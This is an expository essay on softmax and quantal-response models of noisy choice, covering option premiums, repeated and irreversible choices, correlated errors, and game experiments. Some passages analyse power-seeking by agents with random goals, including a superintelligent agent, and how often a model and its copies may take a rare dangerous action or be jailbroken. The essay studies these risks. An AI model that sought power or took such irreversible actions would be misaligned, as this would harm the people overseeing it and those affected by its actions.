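Tarsney also considers an agent with unknown goals, but assumes that it maximizes expected utility exactly. The agent's utility function comes from a random process that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent among all outcomes. The agent chooses between situations, each of which lets it bring about certain lotteries over outcomes. It has more power in a situation that offers a wider range of lotteries.

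In the simplest of several definitions of "wider", one situation offers everything the other does and something more. Suppose one door leads to an apple and another leads to a choice between an apple and a cherry. Half of all random agents prefer the cherry and take the second door. The other half prefer the apple, so they are indifferent between the doors and toss a coin. The second door therefore gets 75% of the choices. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose the wider situation in this sense, but not certain to.

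Certainty requires the stronger condition that the better situation exp
and the available lotteries in every direction. An all-purpose resource that improves the chance of success at any goal would do roughly this. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes then strictly gains, so every exact maximizer takes the resource, however slight the expansion. This result is the most sensitive to noise, because a softmax agent barely responds when the expansion is slight enough.

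Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and in one situation the agent can rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other two. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third can get an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 0.8 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the others can get 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. So even without noise, the situation a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kinds of utility functions are common.

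The prediction is more robust when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other situation, and the margin can be large enough to outweigh considerable noise in the agent's choices. Suppose there are nine outcomes and the agent's utility for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1. On average, its favorite is worth 0.9, while a lottery with equal chances of all nine is worth 0.5. With a margin of 0.4 and β = 10, a softmax agent would choose absolute power over the lottery 98% of the time. This comparison ignores the risk of failing to gain power, which Tarsney recognizes could be high. He leaves the size of the tendency for later work, but says even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying enough.

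### What a menu is worth

In Tarsney's framework, a second option adds nothing for an agent that already has its favorite. A softmax agent may value its options differently. In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation sets the value of a situation equal to the value of the best action available, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the situations that follow. The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum with

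V = (1/β) × ln[exp(βQ₁) + … + exp(βQₙ)],

where Qᵢ is the value of action i, again counting what follows. This equals the average value of the agent's choice plus the entropy bonus that Pitis derives from axioms about choice. If there are k actions of equal value q, the sum inside the brackets is k × exp(βq), so

V = q + (ln k)/β.

The second term is the option premium. At β = 10, two equally good options are worth 0.069 more than one, and at β = 1000 they are worth 0.0007 more. With 20 equally good options, the premium is 0.30 at β = 10 and 0.003 at β = 1000.

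Suppose the agent can commit now to one conversion method, or wait and choose between two equally good methods. Keeping both methods open gives waiting a margin of (ln 2)/β. The agent multiplies this margin by β when it chooses, so the log-odds of waiting are ln 2 and the probability is two thirds, whatever the value of β. The probability would be the same if the agent chose once among three complete plans, two of which involve waiting, because the margin carries the effect of the number of options back to the earlier decision.

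Noise affects the choice once keeping both methods open reduces utility by c, because the log-odds of keeping them open are then ln 2 − βc. With c = 0.05, the agent keeps them open with probability 0.655 at β = 1, 0.548 at β = 10 and 0.013 at β = 100. More noise (lower β) makes an agent that values menus in this way more inclined to keep its options open, since it is more likely than not to do so whenever c is below (ln 2)/β.

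### Liking options and fearing mistakes

*Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that in the standard model of softmax choice over time, the agent always prefers larger menus. This is easiest to explain if the random disturbances are real changes in how much the agent values each option. Every additional option then offers another chance of a pleasant surprise, and the agent can ignore the option if the surprise doesn't come. If the disturbances are mistakes, every additional option is another one the agent could choose by accident.

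To allow for both, Fudenberg and Strzalecki subtract a penalty of κ × ln k from the value of a menu with k options, in units where β is 1. At κ = 0, the agent has the full premium. At κ = 1, a second, equally good option adds nothing, and the agent prefers to remove any option worse than average. Above 1, the agent wants to add only options that are sufficiently better than those it has. In one example, a student can start work now and stay in a fixed job, or go to college and later choose between two jobs. All the jobs are equally attractive, and so are the two starting activities. With a discount factor of 0.95, the probability of choosing college is 0.66 at κ = 0 and 0.50 at κ = 1.

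An agent can also like large menus without wanting to postpone its choice. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with κ = 0, which has the full option premium, prefers to choose early if the options and the timing of the outcome are the same either way. This agent values the act of choosing and, because it discounts the future, wants that value soon. Agents with κ of 1 or more prefer to choose later.

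*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020) applies the same penalty to road networks. In its example, there are three equally good routes: one goes directly to the destination, and the other two share a road that splits partway along. The usual model gives each route a probability of one third, as in the bus example. With κ = 1, the direct route gets one half and the others a quarter each. Knies and colleagues fitted the model to GPS data from real traffic and concluded that drivers are averse to larger choice sets. But as the example shows, the penalty also corrects for overlapping routes, so a positive κ may partly reflect similarity between routes rather than a dislike of choosing.

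The full premium can be badly misleading for an agent whose noise consists of mistakes. Suppose the agent has a method that succeeds with probability 0.900 and is given a second method that is certain to fail. At β = 1, the soft Bellman equation raises the value of the menu from 0.900 to 1.241, but the agent's success rate falls to 0.640 because it picks the failing method 29% of the time. An agent that cared only about success and could foresee its own mistakes would give up as much as 0.26 in utility to have the failing method removed. At β = 10, it would give up only about 0.0001.

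## Repeated choices and long plans

A margin that barely affects one choice may recur many times. At β = 10, the agent reserves the spare server with probability 0.5125. If it faces 100 such jobs with fresh noise each time, it reserves for about 51 of them, compared with 50 for a fair coin. Its reservations save an average of 0.256 jobs per batch of 100, only slightly more than the 0.250 a coin would save.

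A longer series makes the preference easier to detect but no stronger. After a million jobs, the agent has still reserved for only about 51% of them.

### One choice between two plans

Suppose the agent's goals and the facts about servers stay the same, but it decides once, before the first job, whether to reserve for all 100 jobs or for none. If the values of the jobs add up, the margin between the plans is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. At β = 10 the log-odds are 5, and the agent picks the better plan with probability 0.993.

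This calculation assumes the noise stays the same size while the margin grows a hundredfold. That assumption is reasonable if the noise comes from a random draw at the moment of choice, but less so if it comes from estimating what the server is worth. If the agent adds up 100 estimates with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, so their total is typically only ten times as large as one error. The margin is then ten times larger relative to the noise, and the agent picks the better plan with probability 0.62. If the agent makes the same mistake about spare servers in every estimate, the total error also grows a hundredfold and the probability stays at 0.5125. Contextual utility also gives 0.5125, because the range of possible outcomes grows from one job to 100.

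The calculation also assumes that the agent has only two plans to choose from. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the softmax rule to whole sequences of actions, so that a sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An agent that can reserve for some jobs and not for others has 2¹⁰⁰ plans. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the probability of each plan splits into 100 factors, one per job. The agent therefore reserves for each job with probability 0.5125, as if it had made 100 separate choices. Always reserving is still 148 times as likely as never reserving, but the agent hardly ever does either, because nearly all the plans reserve for some jobs and not others.

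So a small margin becomes decisive in this way only if something limits the agent to a few consistent plans, such as having to set a standing rule in advance.

### Noise in steps, paths and policies

A step-level model applies the softmax rule at each decision, while a path-level model applies it to complete sequences. The two give the same probabilities for the batch of jobs, but they can differ when one first step allows more continuations than another. Suppose one step leads to a result worth 0.900, and another leads to a choice between two results worth 0.905 each. At β = 10, a step-level agent that judges each step by its best continuation reaches the 0.900 result with probability 0.488 and each of the better ones with probability 0.256. A path-level agent reaches the 0.900 result with probability 0.322 and each of the others with probability 0.339.

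Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The path-level model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven in 53.0% of 7,403 test trips, compared with 50.4% for the step-level model. A driver who chose afresh at each junction would produce the same probabilities as the path-level model by valuing each road with the soft Bellman equation, which takes every continuation into account. The path-level model's modest advantage therefore does not show that drivers settle on a complete route before setting off.

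Path-level noise has a stranger effect when chance matters. In the version that Ziebart and colleagues use for uncertain environments, an action's probability depends on the expected exponential of the reward, not the exponential of the expected reward. The odds of reserving the spare server are then

[0.905 exp(β) + 0.095] / [0.900 exp(β) + 0.100].

These odds never exceed 1.0056, so the agent reserves with probability at most 0.5014, however large β is. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the influence of chance on path probabilities among the model's main theoretical drawbacks. Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, addresses this by averaging over chance outcomes before applying the exponential.

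*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the softmax rule to policies instead. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected return. If the 100 jobs look identical to the agent and it does not randomize, its only policies are to always reserve or never reserve, so the probability is again 0.993.

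Noise in the choice of policy also makes mistakes persist. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a commuter takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. For the fifth day, the policy-level model predicts route A, whereas a path-level model given the commuter's goal still predicts route B. The path-level model assumes that each action is independent of earlier ones once the current situation is known. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested both models on records of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The path-level model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy-level model adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes and predicted moves nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games.

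### How to tell which kind of noise an agent has

The Overcooked result is good evidence that people's errors persist, but either a lasting misjudgment or a noisy choice of policy would make them persist. The table shows how these possibilities differ for the spare server at β = 10, if the agent knows the length of each batch in advance.

| Source of noise | Share reserved, 1 job | Share reserved, 10 jobs | Share reserved, 100 jobs | Pattern within a batch |
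|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for every job | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | Mixed |
| One noisy choice between always and never | 0.5125 | 0.622 | 0.993 | All or none |
| One lasting error about spare servers | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | All or none |

An observer would need many batches of different lengths, with a new error drawn for each batch. If the agent always reserves for all the jobs in a batch or for none, the error is not redrawn for each job. If the share of batches in which it reserves also rises with batch length, the agent is probably weighing whole policies.

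People seem to combine single steps with longer plans. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an online game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. They modeled players as choosing noisily among single links and longer plans for reaching well-known pages, such as the United States article. Adding the longer plans raised the model's accuracy at predicting which of two pages a player was heading for from 62% to 66%. The best fit used about 150 of these plans, with a β of 0.4 for choosing among links and plans and a β of 3.0 for carrying out a plan, although other high values of the β for carrying out a plan fitted about as well.

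Language models produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Sampling temperature sharpens or spreads the probabilities of the next token, so it acts on each step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution over complete answers in the same way. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a model starts its answer with token a 60% of the time and with token b 40% of the time. After a, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, while after b two continuations are equally likely. Halving the temperature lowers the chance of starting with b to 0.308. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them lowers it to 0.213, because no single answer that starts with b is very likely.

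A model can still settle a long series of choices in a few tokens. If it begins by writing that it will reserve a spare for every job, and then follows that plan, one noisy draw determines all 100 reservations. How strongly that draw favors the better plan depends on whether the model's probabilities reflect the value of the whole batch.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Repetition matters much more when a single occurrence is enough to settle the outcome. If an agent takes an irreversible option with probability 0.01 on each of 300 independent occasions, the probability that it takes the option at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

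An instrumental advantage may contribute very little to this figure. In a softmax choice between two options, a probability of 0.01 means log-odds of −4.6, so the agent assigns the act lower expected utility than the alternative. The table shows what would happen if the act lost its instrumental advantage and everything else stayed the same.

| Advantage's contribution to the log-odds | Probability per occasion without it | At least once in 300 without it | At least once in 300 with it |
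|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0095 | 0.943 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 0.0061 | 0.840 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.00007 | 0.020 | 0.951 |

At β = 10, an advantage as small as the spare server's contributes 0.05, so the agent would almost certainly perform the act at some point even if it were useless. When the contribution is 5, nearly all of the risk comes from the advantage. The figure is 0.95 in both cases, so it does not show that the agent had an instrumental reason.

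Reducing the noise can make such an act much rarer. If β doubles and the utilities stay the same, the log-odds fall from −4.6 to −9.2 and the probability of at least one occurrence in 300 falls from 0.95 to 0.03. If the overall margin favored the act, a higher β would make it more likely. If the act happened only through lapses at a fixed rate, changing β would make no difference.

Repetition also does not amplify the effect of an expected-utility difference Δ between two irreversible acts. Suppose that on each occasion the agent can permanently acquire a resource or permanently renounce it, but usually does neither. It will eventually do one or the other, but the odds that it acquires the resource rather than renouncing it are only exp(βΔ) to 1, or about 1.05 to 1 when βΔ is 0.05.

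### Errors that copies and occasions share

The at-least-once calculation depends heavily on the choices being independent. If one agent in 100 always takes the act and the others never do, the average probability per occasion is still 0.01, but the probability that a randomly selected agent takes the act at least once in 300 occasions is 0.01, not 0.95. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the independent formula is an upper bound whenever the underlying probability varies. They also give a formula for when that probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. With an average of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1 between an agent's choices, the probability of at least one act in 300 occasions is about 0.28. The expected number of acts is three with or without the correlation, so in the correlated case an agent that takes the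 act at all takes it about 11 times on average.

Repeated choices in one fixed situation can be nearly independent. Bay and Yearick analyzed repeated runs of a small language model on the same mathematics problems and found almost no dependence between runs beyond each problem's own success rate. In other models' results, however, differences between problems produced correlations of 0.4 to 0.6. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a related pattern for mathematics problems and for jailbreaking prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over many problems or prompts generally fell much more slowly, as a power law. Even if a model rarely takes some dangerous action on average, it and every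 copy of it may therefore be quite likely to take that action in a few situations.

Shared errors also limit what an agent can learn from copies of itself. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models, with at most 72 billion parameters, to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. For the median model, an error common to all of its answers to a question accounted for about 91% of the error variance. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the copies' errors had been independent. Three rounds of debate made the copies agree much more closely but left the shared error almost unchanged.

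If the agent's errors about the spare server were shared to the same degree, averaging 100 estimates would raise its probability of reserving from 0.5125 to only 0.5131, compared with 0.62 for independent errors. Errors in choosing an action could be shared to a quite different degree than errors in estimating a quantity. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar problem when models judged the same items repeatedly. Ten judgments by one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, with no apparent relation to the model's size.

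### Advantages that an agent may waste

An agent that chooses noisily may also misuse what it acquires. Suppose the spare server no longer takes over automatically. The main machine fails in 10% of jobs, and the agent must then either switch to the spare, which rescues the job 5% of the time, or retry the failed machine, which never works. The margin for switching is 0.05, so at β = 10 the agent switches only 62% of the time. How this affects the earlier decision to reserve the spare depends on how the agent values the later choice.

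| Value assigned to the later choice | Margin for reserving | Probability of reserving |
|---|---|---|
| The best option, ignoring its own noise | 0.0050 | 0.5125 |
| The average result of its own noisy choice | 0.0031 | 0.5078 |
| The average result plus an entropy bonus | 0.0097 | 0.5243 |

Cundy and Filan's model of Wikipedia players uses the average result of the agent's own noisy choices. Goeree and colleagues describe the same approach for games with several stages, treating a player's later decisions as those of a separate noisy agent. This approach suits an agent that cares only about finished jobs and can foresee its own mistakes. The entropy bonus nearly doubles the original margin, because owning a spare gives the agent an extra choice, which has value under Pitis's axioms.

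An advantage loses more of its value when the agent must take more correct steps to use it. If it pays off only after ten further steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it keeps about 35% of its value, or more if the agent can correct mistakes along the way. A backup that works automatically keeps all of its value because the agent doesn't have to take any steps to use it.

For an agent that foresees its own mistakes, less noise therefore strengthens an instrumental tendency in two ways. At β = 100, the agent switches to the spare 99.3% of the time, so the margin for reserving recovers to almost 0.005. The agent also responds more strongly to any given margin. Together, these effects mean that a tenfold increase in β raises the log-odds of reserving about sixteenfold, from 0.031 to 0.497.

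## Quantal response equilibrium in games

In a game, the payoff differences between a player's options depend on what the other players are likely to do, so noise in one player's choices changes the differences everyone faces. A small difference can then affect behavior much more or much less than it would when an agent decides whether to reserve a spare server, whose value doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

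### Noisy responses to noisy responses

Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, possibly random, in which no player could get a higher expected payoff by changing only its own choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player instead chooses noisily. In the softmax version, player i takes option a with probability

Pᵢ(a) proportional to exp[β × Uᵢ(a, P₋ᵢ)],

where P₋ᵢ stands for the other players' choice probabilities and Uᵢ is the expected utility of option a against them. The others' probabilities depend on Pᵢ in the same way. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a set of probabilities that the rule turns back into itself. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that every finite game has at least one, and that if the equilibria settle on a limit as β grows, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

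The following game is a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row wants to match Column's choice, Column wants to avoid a match, and one of Row's prizes is unusually large.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Row $3.20, Column $0.40 | Row $0.40, Column $0.80 |
| Bottom | Row $0.40, Column $0.80 | Row $0.80, Column $0.40 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and r the probability that Column plays Right. Row's margin for Top is 2.80 − 3.20r dollars, and Column's margin for Right is 0.80p − 0.40 dollars. In the Nash equilibrium both margins are zero, so r = 7/8 and p = 1/2. The value of p depends only on Column's prizes, because Row must keep Column indifferent. Raising Row's own prize from $0.80 to $3.20 therefore does not change Row's predicted behavior.

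With softmax noise, the two probabilities must satisfy

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(2.80 − 3.20r))] and r = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(0.80p − 0.40))].

At β = 1 per dollar, repeated substitution solves these equations. If Column plays Left and Right with equal probability, Row's margin is $1.20 and Row plays Top with probability 0.769. Column's expected payoff is then $0.215 higher from Right than from Left, so Column plays Right with probability 0.554. That lowers Row's probability of playing Top to 0.737. After a few more rounds, the probabilities converge to 0.740 for Top and 0.548 for Right.

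At β = 10, the same procedure fails. Row's probability of playing Top jumps back and forth between almost 1 and 0.03. An equilibrium still exists, but finding it requires another numerical method.

| β per dollar | Probability of Top | Probability of Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 0.697 |
| 10 | 0.713 | 0.847 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.875 |

As β rises from zero, Row first goes for the large prize more often. Column responds by playing Right, which makes the large prize harder to win. At β = 10, Row's expected advantage from playing Top is only about 9 cents, compared with $1.20 against an opponent who tosses a coin.

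### People respond to their own prize

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students at the University of Virginia play this game once for money, along with two variants that changed only Row's prize for Top and Left. Fifty students played each version, half of them as Row.

| Row's prize for Top and Left | Nash prediction for Top | Students who played Top | Students who played Right |
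|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 84% |
| $0.44 | 50% | 8% | 20% |

The Nash prediction for Row holds only when the prizes are symmetric. Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of both departures, but not their size. If both players share one β and value money linearly, no value of β predicts that Row plays Top more than about 85% of the time in the $3.20 game or less than about 34% of the time in the $0.44 game.

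The equilibrium assumption is the most likely cause of the mismatch, because people who play a game once have had no chance to learn what others do. Goeree and Holt suggest that players predict each other's choices by introspection, with more noise at each further step of "what does the other player think I will do?" Suppose Row expects Column to toss a coin, and Column anticipates this. At β = 3, Row then plays Top 97% of the time and Column plays Right 76% of the time, which is closer to the students' 96% and 84% than any equilibrium with a shared β. When people played the same games for ten rounds, the effect of Row's own prize was weaker but persisted. In Ochs's game, Row players still favored Top after as many as 50 rounds.

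### How feedback changes the weight of a small advantage

Suppose two agents run jobs at the same data center. Reserving a spare server is worth 0.185 to each agent if the other also reserves, because they split the charge, and −0.175 if the other doesn't. If the other agent reserves with probability 0.5, the expected gain from reserving is the same 0.005 as before, which gives a choice probability of 0.5125 at β = 10. But as each agent becomes more likely to reserve, the other's expected gain grows, making the other more likely to reserve too. In equilibrium, each agent reserves with probability 0.608.

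In the second game, the agents compete for scarce backup capacity, so reserving is worth −0.175 if the other agent reserves and 0.185 if it doesn't. The average is again 0.005, but each agent's extra reservations discourage the other, and the equilibrium probability is 0.507. In either game, the probability would be exactly one half if the average advantage were zero. Feedback multiplies the effect of the advantage by almost nine in the first game and roughly halves it in the second.

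Stronger feedback can make the small advantage nearly irrelevant. If reserving is worth 0.405 when the other agent reserves and −0.395 when it doesn't, there are three equilibria at β = 10, in which the agents reserve 98%, 49% and 2% of the time. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so agents that start above 49% drift toward nearly always reserving, and agents that start below it drift toward nearly never reserving. The advantage only lowers this threshold from 50% to 49%.

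Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback between the players' choices had a large effect. Two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160 cents. The cheaper seller sold one unit, and the other had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting is always profitable, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. When the fraction was 0.2, prices averaged about 68, but when it was 0.8, they averaged 121. Quantal response equilibrium, with a β estimated earlier from a different game, predicted averages of 78 and 128. A seller who expects the other to set a high price some of the time gives up less expected profit by charging a high price too. If both sellers reason this way, prices rise well beyond what either seller's noise would produce alone.

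People also seem to expect others to choose unreliably when the difference in payoffs is small. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, the first player could take a safe payment or trust the second player, who would then choose between an outcome good for both and one that hurt both. When the harmful choice was expensive for the second player, most first players trusted, and nobody chose to do harm. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players took the safe payment. In a third version, the experimenters multiplied the other payoffs by five but kept the cost of harm at 2 cents, and 80% of first players took the safe payment. This caution was reasonable if others choose noisily. At β = 3 per dollar, a second player who would lose only 2 cents by choosing the harmful option would choose it about 49% of the time. Goeree and Holt add that spite or rivalry could also influence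 a decision with so little at stake.

### The traveler's dilemma

In Kaushik Basu's traveler's dilemma (1994), an airline has lost two travelers' identical antiques. Each traveler separately claims an amount, and the airline pays both the lower claim. It also takes a penalty R from whoever claimed more and gives it to the other.

In Goeree and Holt's version, claims ranged from 180 to 300 cents. If both players claim 300, either could gain by claiming 299, since the reward R is more than the lost cent. The same is true whenever both make the same claim above 180, so for any R above 1 cent, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

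Fifty students played the game once with a penalty of R = 180 and once with R = 5, with other games in between and the order alternating across sessions. With the large penalty, close to 80% made the Nash claim, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share made the highest possible claim, and the average claim was 280.

A player needs less confidence in the other player's rationality to justify the Nash claim when R is larger. Suppose the other player will claim either 180 or 300. With R = 5, claiming 300 is better than claiming 180 if the chance that they claim 300 exceeds about 4%. With R = 180, claiming 180 is always better than claiming 300. A larger R also increases the gain from undercutting. Against a claim of 300, moving from 300 to 299 gains 4 cents when R = 5 and 179 cents when R = 180. The size of these gains affects a noisy player's choices, but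 only their sign affects the Nash prediction.

Players kept making high claims as they gained experience. In a repeated version with claims between 80 and 200, the average claim at R = 5 rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. The table gives the averages for the last three rounds.

| Penalty R | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

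The claims in the final five rounds were close to those of a softmax equilibrium. This is stronger evidence for the model than the single-play results, since these players had time to learn what others did. The β that predicted the sellers' prices also came from these rounds. It was 0.12 for each cent of payoff, or 12 per dollar.

### Auctions and the flat maximum

Small margins also complicate the interpretation of experiments. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Laboratory bidders tend to bid more than the Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders, who care only about expected profit. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) objected that researchers had measured how far bids were from the prediction, when they should have measured how much expected payoff the bidders lost.

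A bid can be well above the best one and lose little expected profit. Suppose a bidder values an item at $8 and faces one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In equilibrium, the rival bids half its value, so a bid of b dollars, up to 5, wins with probability b/5 and earns an expected profit of b(8 − b)/5. The best bid is $4, with an expected profit of $3.20. A bid of $4.80 is 20% too high but earns $3.07, only 4% less. Economists call this a flat maximum because the profit curve is nearly level around its peak. Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models.

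Harrison had criticized experiments by Cox, Smith and Walker. They replied in a comment with the same title as Harrison's paper, disputing the view that payoffs are a more natural basis for a test than bids. They also objected that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

Harrison's argument shows that large bidding errors can reduce expected earnings only slightly, but it doesn't explain why people err mostly on the high side. In the example, bidding $3.20 reduces expected earnings by exactly as much as bidding $4.80. The argument also weakens evidence for the theory, because bids near the prediction are equally unconvincing when other bids would earn almost as much. Explaining a consistent tendency to overbid requires some asymmetry, which many economists have looked for in preferences, such as aversion to risk or to the regret of losing.

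Another possible asymmetry in quantal response models is in the costs of errors. Goeree and Holt point out that if overshooting the best decision costs much less than undershooting it, decisions should err upward. Two auctions can illustrate this, each with two bidders, whole-dollar bids and a coin toss for ties. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be $0, $2 or $4 in the first auction, and $0, $3 or $7 in the second. In both, bidding $0, $1 and $2 for the three values is a Nash equilibrium. The table shows the expected payoff for a bidder with the highest value against a rival who bids this way, and how often a softmax bidder with β = 2 per dollar would bid too low or too high.

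| Highest value | Expected profit from bidding $1 | From $2 | From $3 | Bids below $2 | Bids above $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1.50 | $1.67 | $1.00 | 40% | 14% |
| $7 | $3.00 | $4.17 | $4.00 | 5% | 43% |

The same amount of noise produces mostly low bids in one auction and mostly high bids in the other. Feedback strengthens the overbidding in the second, since a rival who often bids $3 makes a bid of $2 less likely to win. Quantal response thus turns the flat maximum into a testable prediction that errors should be common where they reduce expected payoffs only slightly, and mostly in the direction that reduces them less. But it can't explain overbidding where errors in both directions reduce expected payoffs equally, so risk aversion or something similar may still be necessary.

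Noise in choosing a bid is only one possible source of overbidding. *Identifying the Source of Misbehavior in First-Price Auctions with Bounds on Overbidding* (Rezende, 2006) separates it from mistakes about what the item is worth and mistakes about what rivals will bid. Quantal response equilibrium rules out the last kind by assuming that every player has correct beliefs about the others' choice probabilities.

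### Whether the model can fail

In 2008 Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued that the general form of quantal response equilibrium has no testable content in a single game, because it "can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal form game". The general form allows each option to have its own kind of disturbance, including lopsided ones that make an agent usually take the worse option, so a researcher who chooses the disturbances freely can reproduce any observed frequencies.

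Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed regular quantal response equilibrium, which drops the disturbances and restricts the choice probabilities directly. The probabilities must change continuously with payoffs, raising an option's payoff must make it more likely to be chosen, and an option with a higher payoff must be more likely to be chosen than one with a lower payoff. Softmax and probit meet these conditions, as does any model with independent and identically distributed disturbances that can take any value.

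These conditions rule out many choice probabilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always pays less than defecting, players must cooperate less than half the time. In the $3.20 version of matching pennies, the probability of Top must be above 1/2 and that of Right between 1/2 and 7/8. Only 19% of all possible pairs of probabilities meet both requirements. The students' choices, 96% Top and 84% Right, do, although no softmax equilibrium with a shared β comes close to them. Goeree and colleagues add that fitting one β to several games at once restricts the model much further.

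A test across games can also relax the assumptions about noise. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie 2024), a Bank of Canada working paper, allows each player any increasing utility for money and almost any distribution of disturbances, as long as both stay the same from game to game. With enough variation in the prizes, this assumption makes the model testable again. In simulations, the test rejected the model almost every time when the players followed a different theory. When the players did follow quantal response, a test that assumed the wrong utility or noise distribution could reject the model more than 90% of the time, although it was meant to do so only 5% of the time.

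Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a matching pennies experiment. They rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under conventional assumptions, but for only 30% when they allowed flexible utility and noise. They also strongly rejected the softmax (logit) form. Compared with softmax noise, the estimated disturbances were more often very small or extremely large, and less often moderate. Participants also tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen.

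Both findings affect the weight of a small advantage. Because small disturbances are more frequent, a slight advantage decides the choice more often than a softmax model with similar overall noise would predict. But a bias toward the top of the screen can outweigh a slight advantage for the lower action, which violates the condition that a better option is always more likely to be chosen. A softmax model fitted to such people's choices could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of small margins, depending on where the better option appears.

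### When greater accuracy destabilizes play

The failure of repeated substitution at β = 10 may have a counterpart in actual play, because real players also adjust to what others have recently done. If both players in the $3.20 game did so with β = 10, Row would move to Top, Column would switch to Right, Row would abandon Top, and the cycle would start again.

*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023) uses such cycles to explain why players may stay noisy. Players learn what their options are worth from experience, which is reliable only while the other players' behavior is stable. Compte therefore starts at β = 0 and raises β in small steps, letting the players adjust to one another after each step, until play no longer settles down. The last stable β is the game's limit precision, and the choice probabilities at that β are the prediction.

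For the $3.20 game, this method gives a limit of about 3.9 per dollar, with Top at 84% and Right at 74%. Such a limit exists in almost every game whose only Nash equilibria involve randomizing. More surprisingly, it can also exist in a game that has an equilibrium without randomizing. In one of Compte's examples, three of the four actions beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If both players choose the fourth action, each gets 1, and this is an equilibrium. Playing action 1 against action 4 pays θ, which is always below 1.

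| θ | Limit precision | Probability of action 4 at the limit | Play becomes stable again above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | None | 1.00 | (always stable) |
| 0.50 | 3.02 | 0.43 | 3.24 |
| 0.70 | 2.62 | 0.34 | 7.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.42 | 0.30 | 29 |

Increasing one payoff by 0.01 is enough to stop players from learning the equilibrium, even though that payoff is never the best available against action 4. When θ is high, mistakenly playing action 1 reduces a player's payoff only slightly, so players do it often. That makes action 2 attractive, and play begins to cycle. Players with a β above 29 could settle on action 4 even at θ = 0.90, but players who improve gradually never do.

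Games of undercutting have a similar problem. In one, two players decide when to stop a growing pot of money, and whoever stops first gets 70% of it. At β = 0.5, the best stopping date falls from 58 to 52, 45, 39, 34, 29 and 25 as the players adjust, then jumps back to 58. Once everyone stops early, the pot is so small that stopping late costs little. Many players then stop late, which makes waiting worthwhile again. In the traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200 and a penalty of 10, the process ends with 160 as the most common claim, far above the Nash claim of 80.

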